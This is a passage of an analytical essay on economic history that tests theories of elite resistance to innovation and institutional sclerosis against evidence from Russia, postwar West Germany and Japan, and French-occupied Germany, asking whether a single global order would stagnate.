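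In their reading, Britain's landed aristocracy was secure enough to tolerate industry. The House of Lords protected its interests until after 1906, and the aristocracy kept control for about a century by extending the vote in stages, in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Many aristocrats also had money in trade, so they had less to lose from industrialisation. Prussia's landowners, the Junkers, were less secure in the first half of the nineteenth century and opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism. They became more favourable to industry after the 1850s, when they formed an alliance with industrialists and gained a strong position in the new German constitution. The United States, by contrast, had weak elites and intense competition for votes, and its governments heavily subsidised railways.

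Russia's rulers were powerful, but they feared that industry would gather discontented workers in cities and that railways would let them move around. Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, and his finance minister rejected others because they would encourage "frequent and useless travel". After Russia lost the Crimean War, Alexander II built railways on a large scale, freed the serfs and introduced a Western legal system. The earlier fears turned out to be reasonable, since industrialisation created the working class that took part in the revolution of 1905.

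The Russian case fits the idea that a foreign threat leads rulers to innovate, but it does not separate the effect of the threat from other causes. Acemoglu and Robinson also think the defeat weakened the monarchy at home, which in their model means a lower µ. In the example above, a ruler whose µ fell from 0.2 to 0.05 would start to innovate even if no enemy threatened him again.

Austria-Hungary fits this pattern less well. Emperor Francis I refused to allow a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the government began to promote industry vigorously only after the revolution of 1848. The push came from an uprising at home rather than a foreign army. Neighbours can also make a ruler more conservative, as the French Revolution did by making Francis so afraid of change.

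Nobody has measured µ, which is the weakest part of this history. Ottoman and Chinese elites looked entrenched, and the historian Karl Wittfogel blamed stagnation in such societies on that entrenchment. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these elites were insecure. Many sultans were deposed or killed, and China's Qing rulers were foreign conquerors who faced constant disorder and spent only 1–2% of national income. They may be right, but their theory is hard to refute if rulers can be classified as insecure after they have blocked change. In the published version, Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations "necessarily speculative" and ask for proper statistical tests.

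The British and German elites described as secure had powerful foreign rivals throughout the period. Neither case is therefore evidence of how a secure elite would act under a single global order, where it would have no such rivals.

### Tests on modern data

The model predicts a U-shaped pattern, with reform most common where political competition is very weak or very strong. In *Testing the political replacement effect*, Leonida, Patti and Navarra (2012) found strong support for this pattern in the market reforms of 102 countries between 1980 and 2005.

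*Political competition and financial development* (Assefa, Iona and Leonida, 2024) compared political competition, scored on a ten-point index, with the development of banks and financial markets in 127 countries between 1980 and 2020. The relationship was U-shaped, with the least financial development at intermediate levels of competition. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, the curve was S-shaped, and intermediate competition seemed particularly helpful.

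These results suggest that the middle of the range is dangerous, at least outside rich democracies. They are weaker evidence about very secure rulers, because the index used by Assefa and colleagues measures how open and competitive politics is, and a dictator who allows no opposition may still fear a coup. The results also concern banking, which is very different from invention. Their measure of external threat combines a country's own population, industry and armed forces, so it reflects the country's strength more than the danger from its neighbours.

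In the United States, the relationship looks simpler. In *Political Competition, Policy and Growth*, Besley, Persson and Sturm (2010) found that states with little political competition had higher taxes, lower capital spending and slower income growth. This conflicts less with the replacement effect than it seems to, because even a party that dominates an American state has to win elections under a federal constitution, so it is probably far from µ = 0.5. Over the lower part of the range, both theories predict that less competition means worse policy.

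### When rivals make choices too

Acemoglu and Robinson model invasion as a fixed danger that appears once. In Chaudhry and Garner's *Political Competition Between Countries and Economic Growth* (2006), every government must weigh the stability of its regime against keeping up with its rivals. If one government reduces rent seeking and its economy grows faster, its neighbours become more vulnerable and have more reason to allow innovation. Chaudhry and Garner call this an institutional spillover, and conclude that political fragmentation can raise growth.

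A world of many states could also stagnate, because if every government blocks innovation, none falls behind. In Acemoglu and Robinson's formula, a rival that is no more advanced has no effect on the ruler's choice unless φ is above 1. The advantage of having many states is that one government with unusual politics can allow innovation and put pressure on all the others, whereas in a single global order, one decision to block innovation applies everywhere.

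Rivals may also affect which kinds of institutions survive. Levine and Modica (2022), in *Survival of the Weakest*, model two societies that fight over land. In each society, a commercial elite pays a military elite. Payments are high under "extractive" institutions, where the military elite is in charge, and low under "inclusive" ones. Outsiders, whom neither society can easily attack, help rebels against a conqueror and make new conquests harder.

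When outsiders are weak, one extractive power usually ends up ruling both territories in the long run, whatever the military technology. Conquering its neighbour doubles a military elite's income, which gives it a strong reason to attack. A commercial elite pays the same amount whether or not its country has an empire, so it has no reason to conquer anyone or fight hard to keep a conquest. When outsiders are strong, the two societies usually remain independent. Both can be inclusive if payments under inclusive institutions are low enough and fortifications are weak, because an inclusive empire then breaks up quickly into free and inclusive states. With strong fortifications, both tend to be extractive.

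*Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013), an earlier version of the theory, also found that conflict tends to produce a single dominant power when outsiders have little influence. A world order has no outsiders, so these models give reason to worry about one that forms by conquest. They apply much less to a federation that states join by agreement, or to a lead in technology that makes conquest unnecessary.

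Neither theory shows that a single global order would stop innovating. Levine and Modica assume, rather than derive, that competing inclusive societies innovate more. Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning suggests that an extractive ruler might innovate if he were secure enough, since he would collect much of the gain. The two theories fit together better on how a bad ruler loses power. In Levine and Modica's model, outsiders never start a conflict and matter only when someone inside has a reason to rebel. People in a single global order could have the same reason to rebel, but they would have no outsiders to help them.

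## Statistical tests of institutional sclerosis

The age and growth rate of a political order are easy to look up, unlike a ruler's sense of security. If Olson is right, long-stable places should grow more slowly than places where a war or revolution recently broke up the old interest groups. Researchers have tested this prediction since the early 1980s, mostly on American states and on rich countries after the Second World War.

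### Olson's test on the American states

Olson ran his own test in *The Rise and Decline of Nations*, using data from the United States in the 1960s. To measure how long interest groups in each state had had to organise, he counted from the date of statehood for most states. For the former Confederacy he counted from the end of the Civil War, because he thought Reconstruction had led to new institutions there. Virginia and New York both ratified the Constitution in 1788, so counting from statehood would make both 177 years old in 1965, but Olson's method made Virginia only 100.

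Heckelman reports three correlations from this test, all of which fit the theory. Older states had higher union membership, which Olson used as his measure of coalitions. Income grew more slowly in older states and in states with higher union membership.

They also fit a simpler story about catch-up growth. Much of the South was still poor in the 1960s, and poor regions inside a common market tend to catch up as firms move in to hire cheaper workers. Both explanations can go into one equation:

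growth = *a* + *b* × age + *c* × starting income

Olson's theory implies that *b* is negative, and catch-up implies that *c* is negative. If a researcher leaves out starting income, the estimate of *b* includes part of the catch-up effect whenever older states start richer. Suppose age has no effect, but a state that starts 10% richer grows 0.2 percentage points more slowly each year, and states that are 50 years older start 20% richer. The older states will then grow about 0.4 points more slowly each year, and a regression that omits starting income will attribute the difference to age. Restarting the age count for the Confederate states makes this problem worse, because it assigns a young age to many of the states with the most catching up to do.

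Oates and Wallis (1988), in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, revisited the question with panel data on the states through the twentieth century. They found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly, other things being equal. They also found that younger states typically had relatively large governments, although Olson's theory might lead one to expect small ones.

One version of Oates and Wallis's test supported Olson, but only by attributing all migration between states to sclerosis. That version would wrongly count a retired couple who leave Ohio for the sunshine as evidence for Olson's theory, along with a worker who leaves because a licensing board keeps him out of his trade. Oates and Wallis saw no easy way to separate the two kinds of migration and called the obstacles to testing the theory formidable.

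Better measures of interest groups did not settle the matter either. In 1988 the political scientists Virginia Gray and David Lowery measured group influence in the states more thoroughly than Olson had, and found effects quite different from those he expected. In *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth?* (Brace et al., 1989), Paul Brace and Youssef Cohen objected that Gray and Lowery had misspecified the causes of state growth.

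American states may be the wrong units to compare, because they share a federal government. A lobby that wins a privilege in Washington can slow all fifty economies at once, and a comparison between states would not detect that. Comparing the provinces of a single global order would likewise miss a slowdown that affected all of them.

### Rich countries after 1960

Olson's theory did better in comparisons of countries, which differ more in their institutions than American states do. Lane and Ersson (1986), in *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, tested it on OECD members for the years 1960 to 1983.

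They first checked whether there was a stable difference in growth between countries to explain. Growth varied far more from year to year within countries than it did between them, and slow-moving institutions cannot explain that. The long-run averages also shifted a good deal. In the 1960s Japan grew fastest, at 10.7% a year, and Britain slowest, at 2.8%. From 1971 to 1983 Turkey grew fastest, at 5.5%, and Switzerland slowest, at 1.1%. The correlation between countries' averages in the two periods was 0.52, so the first period accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the second.

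Lane and Ersson then tried to explain why average growth differed between countries. Countries that were poorer in 1957 grew faster, but starting income accounted for less than half of the variation. Next they added the economist Kwang Choi's index of how long each country's political structure had stayed intact. This improved the fit substantially, and institutional age mattered more than starting income. The result held up when they allowed for the size of the service sector, and institutional age predicted average growth better than any measure of public spending.

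The evidence for the mechanism was much weaker than the evidence for the prediction. Union membership had only a slight effect on growth once the equation included starting income, and the link almost vanished after 1970. Lane and Ersson were left asking what institutional sclerosis could be if neither unions nor wealth accounted for it.

One possible answer is that the index instead measures how early a country industrialised. It incorporates a standard measure of when modernising leaders consolidated their power, so the countries it counts as "old" often industrialised early. The five fastest growers over the whole period were Greece, Japan, Portugal, Spain and Turkey, which all started poor. Portugal was under the same dictatorship from the 1930s until 1974, so it is hard to attribute its growth to a recent upheaval. West Germany, despite its defeat in 1945, was already in the slowest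 group, along with Britain and Switzerland.

Some economists count from much further back, when a territory first had a state of any kind. *Multiple steady statehood* cites work by Borcan and colleagues, who found that countries with very early or very late statehood tend to have lower incomes today than those in between. This finding is less relevant to Olson's theory than it seems, because a territory with an ancient state may have been through dozens of revolutions and conquests since, each of which could have broken up its interest groups.

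### What more than fifty studies add up to

In 2007 Heckelman reviewed more than 50 separate works and concluded that they generally, "but certainly not universally", supported institutional sclerosis. He found about equal support in statistical tests and in narrative studies of individual countries. He also found no systematic bias by type of publication or by where the researchers worked.

His table of regression results covers only studies with growth rates as the outcome. He left out tests of other outcomes because there were too many. That makes the table easier to read, but income growth only indirectly measures what premise 2 is about. An economy can grow by adding factories and workers while inventing very little.

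The fifty works also amount to far fewer than fifty independent tests, because most of the regressions compare either countries or American states, and many follow Olson's set-up. If catch-up growth biased one of them, it probably biased others in the same way, and agreement among them would not reveal the error.

Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, statistically combined the published regressions to see whether a study's design affected its findings on Olson's theory. Her conclusion was more pessimistic than Heckelman's. She thinks the theory is too broad and complex to test with regressions alone, and that a proper test also has to examine the institutions through which groups act. Her 2023 review, *Lobbying and Macroeconomic Development*, covers case studies as well as regressions.

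### Counting the groups themselves

Most of these studies relate a country's stability directly to its growth without measuring interest groups, so they cannot show that groups accumulated or that groups slowed growth. Few researchers tested accumulation directly, probably because they lacked the data. It is easy to look up when a constitution took effect, but until recently nobody had comparable counts of interest groups for many countries.

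Bischoff (2003), in *Determinants of the increase in the number of interest groups*, ran one of the direct tests, on 21 OECD countries. He pointed out that interest groups might multiply because a country gets richer and more complex, regardless of how long it has been stable. His results favoured that explanation, since more developed countries had significantly more interest groups but the duration of political stability had no significant effect.

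This counts against premise 1 as Olson stated it, but it offers little reassurance about a rich world order. If wealth produces interest groups, a very productive global economy might have many of them from the start, rather than only after decades of peace.

The evidence that groups slow growth is somewhat better. In *Special-Interest Groups and Growth*, Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2007) assembled 169 counts of interest groups, covering 86 countries at two points in time. Countries with more groups had slower economic growth, and slower growth in both of its main components, the capital stock and productivity. The productivity result comes closest to premise 2, because productivity rises when people find better ways to use the machines and workers they already have.

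Causation remains uncertain because Bischoff's finding implies that rich countries tend to have more groups, and rich countries also have less room for catch-up growth. A regression can control for income but may still miss other things that come with being rich, such as an older population.

In *Special-Interest Groups and Volatility* (2007), the same three economists also found that, among 108 countries, those with more interest groups had steadier growth. Perhaps organised groups protect their members from shocks, or block risky policy changes. Together, the two results suggest that economies with many interest groups grow slowly and smoothly, which is how comfortable stagnation would look to the people living in it.

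All of these tests use the number of groups as a proxy for their power, which is a poor measure. If ten farm lobbies merge into one, the count falls by nine, but the farmers' influence may well grow. Unger and van Waarden deny that more associations means more political influence, and argue that associations can help an economy. Counts would be especially misleading in a world federation, where the most powerful coalition might consist of a few large member governments and never register as an association.

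Some associations also have nothing to do with lobbying. The political scientist Robert Putnam thought that choirs and football clubs build trust, which makes business and government work better. *Social Capital and Regional Economic Growth* (Beugelsdijk and van Schaik, 2003) studied 54 European regions between 1950 and 1998 and found that those with more associational activity grew faster. Choirs and steel cartels are very different organisations, so this finding need not contradict the work on interest groups. But whether associations appear to help or harm growth depends heavily on which kinds a researcher counts.

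### Whether old states become fragile

The growth statistics cover a few decades, or a century at most. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) uses a much longer record to examine whether states become more likely to end as they get older.

Their method, survival analysis, is common in medicine. It measures what share of the states that reached a given age ended soon afterwards. If 200 states last 50 years and 10 of those end within the next decade, the risk at that age is 5% per decade. A person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years. If states did not age, their risk of ending would be the same in their tenth year as in their three-hundredth. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 ancient empires had found this constant risk.

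Scheffer and colleagues used a far larger sample of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). The states came from the MOROS database, and the researchers checked their results against 291 political units in a second database, Seshat. In both, the risk of ending rose over about the first two centuries and then levelled off at a high rate, though some states lasted for millennia.

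The rise in risk is harder to dismiss as a statistical artifact than the levelling off. Fragile states tend to end first, so the average risk among the survivors should fall with age. Something must have outweighed that effect for two centuries. Later, the earlier loss of fragile states might hide a risk that was still rising within each surviving state.

Part of the rise, however, could come from how historians define a state. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that to count as a state, a polity had to have institutions that worked without relying on the ruler's charisma. A conqueror's realm that fell apart when he died might therefore be left out, and omitting such early failures makes young states look safer than they were. This could distort the results for the first few decades, but it seems unlikely to explain a rise that continued for two hundred years.

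Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, increasing complexity, growing inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes, but they did not test these against one another. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist and co-author, said in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that whether they bring down a state depends on what is happening inside it. The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, for example, went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and took longer to recover each time.

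A rising risk of collapse is not evidence of slower innovation, even though extractive institutions sound like Olson's coalitions. Scheffer and colleagues analysed how long states lasted, not what they invented. However much or little a state invents, its survival also depends on whether a stronger neighbour attacks it. The endings in MOROS also vary widely. Kemp includes complete collapses, Rome's change from republic to empire, and coups that brought a new dynasty to power in China. A collapse could remove all the guilds and landlords that a coup at court might leave in place.

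If anything, the ageing of states is evidence against permanent stagnation. An order that grew more fragile for two centuries would probably break down eventually, and the breakdown might remove its interest groups. Even a constant risk adds up. A state with a 5% risk of breaking down each decade has about a 0.6% chance of lasting another thousand years, while at 0.05% per decade the chance is 95%. A world order would therefore need a risk far below 5% per decade to stagnate without interruption for a very long time.

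How much safer a single world order would be depends partly on how often neighbours ended past states. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* roughly estimates this with a computer simulation of agrarian states in the Old World. In its standard runs, growing neighbours annexed about 70% of states. The other 30% collapsed from within, when the elite grew too large for the positions available to it. Larger states had fewer rivals able to invade them, so they were more likely to end through internal crisis, as all the largest empires did. This suggests that an order without neighbours could still collapse from within, but the model assumes that every agrarian state is subject to this kind of crisis, and an AI-run economy might not be.

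The growth regressions also use data from countries that had foreign rivals, so the estimates already reflect any limits those rivals put on the harm interest groups could do. If those limits were strong, coalitions in a single global order could do more harm than any of these studies found.

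## Defeat and occupation as tests

West Germany and Japan, Olson's best-known examples of countries that lost their distributional coalitions through defeat, grew much faster after 1945 than Britain, whose coalitions he thought had survived the war intact. West German output grew by about 8% a year in the 1950s, while Britain's grew by less than 3%. In the 1960s, Japan's output grew almost four times as fast as Britain's.

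This could support premise 3 only if defeat removed the coalitions and their removal caused the growth. Economists have disputed both points.

### Three explanations that all fit Britain

Reconstruction growth is the fast growth of an economy after a war, as it returns to the path its skills and technology allow. If bombs have cut the railway between a coal mine and a steelworks, the steelworks stands idle, and repairing the line restores its output without new machines or laws. Catch-up growth comes from adopting technology that richer countries already use. Neither kind of growth requires the end of any interest group, and explaining postwar growth by either one leads to different predictions from those of Olson's theory.

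| Explanation | When fast growth should end | Which undefeated countries should grow fast |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed coalitions | When new coalitions have formed, probably after decades | None that have long been stable |
| Reconstruction | When output is back on its pre-war path | Those whose output fell a lot anyway |
| Catch-up | When the country gets close to the technological leaders | Those that started poor |

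All three explanations predict slow growth in Britain, so the British case can't help us choose between them. Britain had long been stable and was richer than Germany. Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008), in *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*, estimate that British output in 1948 was 13% above its last pre-war level, while output in the western zones of Germany was 64% of its 1938 level. In 1950, West German output per hour worked was 62% of Britain's.

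Poor countries that avoided the war are more informative. Portugal, for example, grew fast under a long-lived dictatorship, which fits catch-up growth better than Olson's theory.

Dumke (1990), in *Reassessing the Wirtschaftswunder*, tested reconstruction and catch-up as explanations for growth in 16 rich OECD countries between 1950 and 1980, and found that both contributed substantially. He suggested that reconstruction might continue for so long because war had left countries with too little equipment for their people's skills, so each new machine added an unusually large amount to output.

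### Where West Germany's growth came from

Eichengreen and Ritschl used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per hour into a part that comes from giving workers more capital and a part that comes from everything else, from better technology to more reliable coal deliveries. The second part is called total factor productivity growth. They made the standard assumption that 1% more capital per hour raises output per hour by a third of 1%. West German output per hour grew by 6.94% a year in the 1950s and capital per hour by 4.64%, so total factor productivity grew by 6.94 − 4.64/3, or about 5.4% a year.

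| Growth per year | Output | Output per hour | Capital per hour | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1950–60 | 8.0% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Britain, 1950–60 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| West Germany, 1960–73 | 3.5% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 1.8% |
| Britain, 1960–73 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 6.0% | 1.9% |

In West Germany, capital per hour grew more slowly than output per hour. If the country had simply been building up capital that it lacked, capital per hour should have grown about three times as fast as output per hour. The movement of workers off farms doesn't explain much of the growth either. The share of workers outside agriculture rose from 77.8% to 86.7% over the decade. Eichengreen and Ritschl calculate that this added only about 0.7 percentage points a year, even on the extreme assumption that those who left farms had been producing nothing.

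They think the main cause was how far the economy had fallen. From mid-1944 Allied bombers concentrated on power stations, synthetic fuel plants and railways, and output in what became West Germany fell by about two-thirds in a year. Most of the factories survived, and industrial capacity in 1948 was 13% higher than in 1936. But coal was scarce and hard to move. Productivity fell by 69% between 1944 and 1946, compared with 12% in Britain, and in 1950 it was still about a third below its 1944 level. West Germany could therefore grow for years just by getting its existing factories to work properly again. Output per person climbed back to its 1900–1913 trend.

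The timing is also a problem for Olson's theory. West German productivity growth fell to the British rate in the 1960s, although some estimates put it higher. If coalitions explain the slowdown, West Germany must have rebuilt in about fifteen years a set of coalitions like the one Britain had been accumulating since the seventeenth century.

Eichengreen and Ritschl also compared 15 Western European countries, predicting growth in the 1950s from starting income, farm employment and the fall in output across the war. When they measured that fall from 1938 to 1948, as an earlier study had done, West Germany grew 1.1 percentage points a year faster than predicted. Measuring it from 1941 to 1946, which captures the collapse better, cut the gap to about 0.6 points, and a more exact measure of growth cut it to less than 0.3. Neither of the smaller gaps is statistically distinguishable from zero.

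That leaves little for a uniquely German shake-up to explain, but I would not call it a clean test of Olson's theory.

Most of the countries whose output fell furthest had been defeated or occupied, so the fall may reflect destroyed coalitions as well as damaged railways. Separating the two requires examining the coalitions directly.

### What happened to West Germany's coalitions

Many of the organisations behind Germany's war economy survived its defeat or soon came back. The British occupation authorities revived the old business associations to help plan production, and officials admitted that they could not rebuild the economy without the associations' expertise. Apart from a few of the worst Nazi collaborators, the people who had organised the war economy went on to run big business in the 1950s.

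American officials split the chemical company IG Farben into four firms, and that change lasted. They also broke up the big Berlin banks, but the regional successors of Deutsche Bank kept a joint shadow board that approved large loans and shared out revenue. The banks merged again after West Germany regained its sovereignty in 1955.

German courts had enforced cartel agreements since 1897. Ludwig Erhard, West Germany's first economics minister, wanted a strict law against cartels, but a first draft failed in 1951 and heavy industry delayed the final law until 1957. The law made most cartels illegal but exempted the sectors that governments had regulated since the Depression. Rules from the 1930s continued to shelter banks, insurers, transport firms and pharmacies from competition, and gave midwives a monopoly.

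The trade unions, which the Nazis had crushed, returned in much the same form as in the 1920s, with about 16 industrial unions and many of the same leaders. The Junkers did disappear as a powerful group, losing their estates in the east, but West Germany's farm lobby remained strong without them.

Eichengreen and Ritschl conclude that no shake-up destroyed the existing coalitions, and that stable institutions helped the recovery. They support the first claim much better than the second. An association can keep its name and staff while losing influence, so their evidence doesn't prove that every coalition was as strong as before. But West Germany in the 1950s was clearly full of organised interests, and it still grew at 8% a year.

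Britain had similar restrictions on competition. Collusive agreements covered about 60% of its manufacturing during the 1930s and the war, and Parliament didn't seriously try to discourage them until 1956. Cartels therefore can't explain much of the difference between the two countries.

Unions might explain more. Britain had scores of craft unions, often several in one factory. Eichengreen and Ritschl cite a study of 137 British industries in which productivity grew up to one percentage point a year more slowly where workplaces had multiple unions. This fits Olson's view that narrow groups do more harm than broad ones, but it does not show that defeat gave Germany broad unions, because German workers already had industrial unions before Hitler.

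The economy may also shape the institutions. *Institutions and Economic Growth* (Booth, Melling and Dartmann, 1997) compares West Germany, Sweden and Britain between 1945 and 1955, and argues that changing markets and politics helped determine which institutions emerged. Unemployment may have been one influence. At the start of the 1950s it was close to 10% in West Germany, largely because of refugees from the east, and below 2% in Britain. West German unions were therefore less able than British ones to demand higher wages, however they were organised.

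Sweden fits poorly with a simple version of Olson's theory, since it grew well after the war without having been invaded. Olson credited this growth to its broad labour federation. If he was right, a country can acquire less harmful interest groups in peacetime, so defeat is not the only remedy for sclerosis.

### Why defeat in 1918 had a different result

Germany also lost the First World War, and a revolution overthrew its monarchy, but no economic miracle followed. German output grew by only 0.6% a year between 1913 and 1929, a period that includes the war. A defender of Olson could reply that after the first defeat the Allies occupied only the Rhineland and left the landowners, cartels and civil service in place. But many of these groups also survived the second defeat, so this can only be part of the explanation.

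The victors demanded crushing reparations from Germany after 1918, but treated it very differently after the Second World War. *The German Economic Miracle, Then and Now* (Eichengreen, 2025), a review of two recent books, describes how much of West Germany's recovery depended on foreign decisions. Tobias Straumann's *Out of Hitler's Shadow* argues that the miracle would not have lasted without the London Debt Agreement of 1953. West Germany agreed to repay its older foreign loans, and its creditors postponed all reparations until the two Germanys reunified.

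The other book, by Carl-Ludwig Holtfrerich, is a biography of Edward Tenenbaum, an adviser to the American military government. Holtfrerich credits Tenenbaum, rather than Erhard, with designing the currency reform of June 1948. The reform replaced the old money at roughly ten to one, and Erhard abolished most price controls a day later. Goods quickly reappeared in the shops.

Victory had also been expensive for Britain. Eichengreen and Ritschl report that British public debt after the war was 175% of national income, while West Germany's stayed below 25% until the 1970s. West Germany could therefore keep taxes low and had fewer problems paying for imports.

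Eichengreen thinks the Cold War was a major reason for the victors' generosity. They feared the Soviet Union and wanted West German industry running at full capacity. France's plan for joint control of coal and steel then reassured West Germany's neighbours that this industry would not threaten them again. So external competition, here with the Soviet Union, contributed to the recovery in a way unrelated to coalitions. A single global order would have no outside rival, so it would lack this reason to rebuild a rebellious province it had crushed.

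### What the occupation changed in Japan

Japan fits Olson's account better than West Germany does. The American-led occupation, which lasted until 1952, abolished the hereditary peerage and the army and navy, whose officers had dominated politics in the 1930s. It also dissolved the family holding companies that controlled the zaibatsu, industrial and financial conglomerates such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi. Under a land reform, the government bought out landlords and sold their fields cheaply to tenants. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth.

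Other groups did well. The occupiers governed through the Japanese civil service, so the economic ministries kept most of their staff, and they no longer had to compete with the military for influence. The big banks escaped a break-up. Officials listed more than 300 large companies for possible break-up but split fewer than twenty, because Washington had come to care more about recovery than reform. During the 1950s many former zaibatsu firms regrouped around their old banks, without the families in charge. The new farm owners joined cooperatives that became one of the country's strongest lobbies and won high rice prices and protection from imports.

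Reconstruction can explain Japan's growth only until about the mid-1950s, when income per person regained its pre-war level. The economy continued to grow by roughly 10% a year until the early 1970s. Catch-up is a better explanation. Japanese income per person in 1950 was only about a fifth of the American level, so firms had a great deal of foreign technology to adopt.

They may have adopted it faster because the generals and landlords had gone. But Japan had also industrialised quickly before the war, when those groups were still powerful, so it is hard to say how much their removal helped.

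### French rule in Germany after 1792

The wars that followed the French Revolution allow a more careful comparison. French armies occupied some German states and not others, mainly for military reasons. Where they ruled, they abolished guilds, ended what remained of serfdom and introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) compared the occupied states with the others to study whether removing old privileges leads to faster growth.

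Some of those privileges had obstructed new technology. Guild restrictions in Cologne and Aachen had delayed the use of spinning and weaving machines. An earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009), describes a similar case in Venice. For most of the seventeenth century, guild rules there prohibited the types of cloth that English and Dutch producers were selling successfully abroad.

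The 2011 study divides Germany into 19 territories and counts the years of French rule in each, from 19 in the Rhineland to none in the south and east. It measures prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. These are the averages for the 13 territories west of the river Elbe, where conditions were most alike:

| Share of people in towns | 1800 | 1850 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
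| Eight occupied territories | 11.8% | 15.0% | 43.6% |
| Five unoccupied territories | 8.5% | 12.4% | 35.6% |

The gap was about 3 percentage points in both 1800 and 1850 and grew to 8 by 1900. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the wars did damage at first, and that open markets became most valuable once industrial technology spread to Germany. In their main estimate, 19 years of French rule raised urbanisation by 12 percentage points by 1900. This estimate is imprecise, and the effect in 1900 is not statistically significant on its own. Together, the effects for 1850, 1875 and 1900 are borderline significant, but they are far from significant when each territory counts equally instead of in proportion to its population.

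Acemoglu and colleagues also checked whether the reforms could explain the effect. They dated four reforms in every territory: the civil code, the end of serfdom, land reform and the abolition of guilds. Their index is the average number of years these reforms had been in force. By 1850 it was 50 years in the Rhineland and 12 in Württemberg.

Some unoccupied states had also reformed, perhaps because they feared France, so a simple comparison could mislead. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used only the differences in reform that the length of French rule predicts. Each additional year on the reform index was associated with 0.29 percentage points more urbanisation. By 1900 the Rhineland was 46 years ahead of the average unoccupied territory in the west on this index, which would correspond to about 13 percentage points more urbanisation.

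Another of their results bears on Olson's idea that merging jurisdictions weakens old coalitions. Napoleon's reorganisation merged hundreds of small German states into fewer than forty, which by his reasoning should have undermined many local guilds. Yet territories assembled from more of the old states urbanised more slowly, if anything. Those territories may have differed in other ways, but the result gives little support to the hope that a world government would begin with a burst of growth.

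### Patents in the occupied counties

The growth of towns is only a rough guide to innovation. Donges, Meier and Silva (2021), in *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation*, looked at patents in German counties around 1900. Counties with the longest French occupation had more than twice as many patents per person as unoccupied ones, and more than 2.5 times as many in chemicals and electrical engineering, the advanced industries of the time.

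Donges and colleagues tested which reforms mattered most by comparing counties where a given reform should have made more difference with those where it should have made less, and by comparing patents filed by firms with those filed by individuals. The civil code and the abolition of guilds seem to have had more effect than the end of serfdom or land reform. This evidence supports premise 2 more directly than growth statistics do, because the outcome studied is invention and the guilds were the kind of coalition Olson had in mind.

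Donges and colleagues use the peace settlement after Napoleon's defeat to address the objection that the occupied areas may have been more promising to begin with. Prussia wanted Saxony, which people considered one of the most prosperous parts of Germany. Britain and Austria refused, and Prussia received the Rhineland and Westphalia instead. By about 1900 these second-choice regions were significantly more innovative than Saxony.

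This is good evidence that contemporaries did not expect the Rhineland to pull ahead. It can't show how inventive the Rhineland already was, because nationwide patent data begin only in 1877.

### Objections to the French evidence

In *The French revolution and German industrialization*, Kopsidis and Bromley (2015) argue that Acemoglu and colleagues got much of the history wrong. Kopsidis and Bromley drop the end of serfdom from the index, because serfdom had almost disappeared before the French arrived, and correct 31 of the 57 dates for the other three reforms. In Westphalia, for example, the original index counts the civil code as in force from 1810 to 1815 and again from 1900. Kopsidis and Bromley argue that Prussia, which took over Westphalia, never restored the old legal order, so they count 40 years of legal reform there by 1850 instead of 5.

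These corrections make the occupied and unoccupied territories look much more alike. In the original index for 1850, the occupied territories averaged 32 years and the unoccupied ones west of the Elbe 16. Kopsidis and Bromley's averages are 33 for the occupied territories, 28.5 for the unoccupied west and 32 for the territories east of the Elbe. But these are simple averages, while the original figures were weighted by population. Weighted the same way, the corrected figures are about 34 for the occupied territories, 27 for the unoccupied west and 34 for the east. This leaves a gap of about seven years between the occupied territories and the unoccupied west, less than half the original gap.

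Kopsidis and Bromley also doubt that a few years of foreign rule could change behaviour half a century later. They say only 5% of Germans lived under French rule for more than six years, but the populations in their table imply about 14%. Their broader point still holds. Even with the original dates, reform advanced faster in the unoccupied territories than in those the French held for three or six years. Only the Rhineland and the neighbouring Palatinate, which the French held for 19 years, were clearly ahead. The link between occupation and reform therefore depends heavily on two places that may have prospered for other reasons.

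Kopsidis and Bromley think coal, which several regions began to produce shortly after 1840, explains the growth of industry and towns better than French reforms do. Acemoglu and colleagues had repeated their analysis without the coal-rich Ruhr and found a similar effect, but the Ruhr was not the only coalfield in the occupied west.

Another possible explanation is that the west of Prussia was ahead all along. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, studied 447 counties that belonged to Prussia by the late nineteenth century, using data on wages, teachers' incomes, taxes, employment and urbanisation. The French had ruled 238 of them, 204 of which were in the west. Landlords in the Rhineland had lost much of their power by the sixteenth century, and around 1800 the Rhineland already had nine industrial regions, while central and north-eastern Prussia had none. After allowing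 for such regional differences, Edwards found no favourable effect of French rule.

When Acemoglu and colleagues also allowed for how far east each territory lay, their estimated effect became larger. They followed the same places before and after the occupation, but had very few places to compare. Edwards had far more, but his outcomes all date from 1871 or later. He did not examine patents, so his results do not directly contradict those of Donges and colleagues, though the Rhineland's early lead could have affected patents too. The French reforms may well have helped the Rhineland, but a doubling of patents is too large to attribute to them with much confidence.

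Kopsidis and Bromley also show that a conqueror can protect old privileges. Napoleon needed troops from his German allies and support from the nobility. In his satellite states, lords could redefine their feudal rights as ordinary private property, which the civil code then protected. Kopsidis and Bromley think this preserved the lords' position in south-western Germany until the revolution of 1848.

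### Who removes coalitions, and who keeps them out

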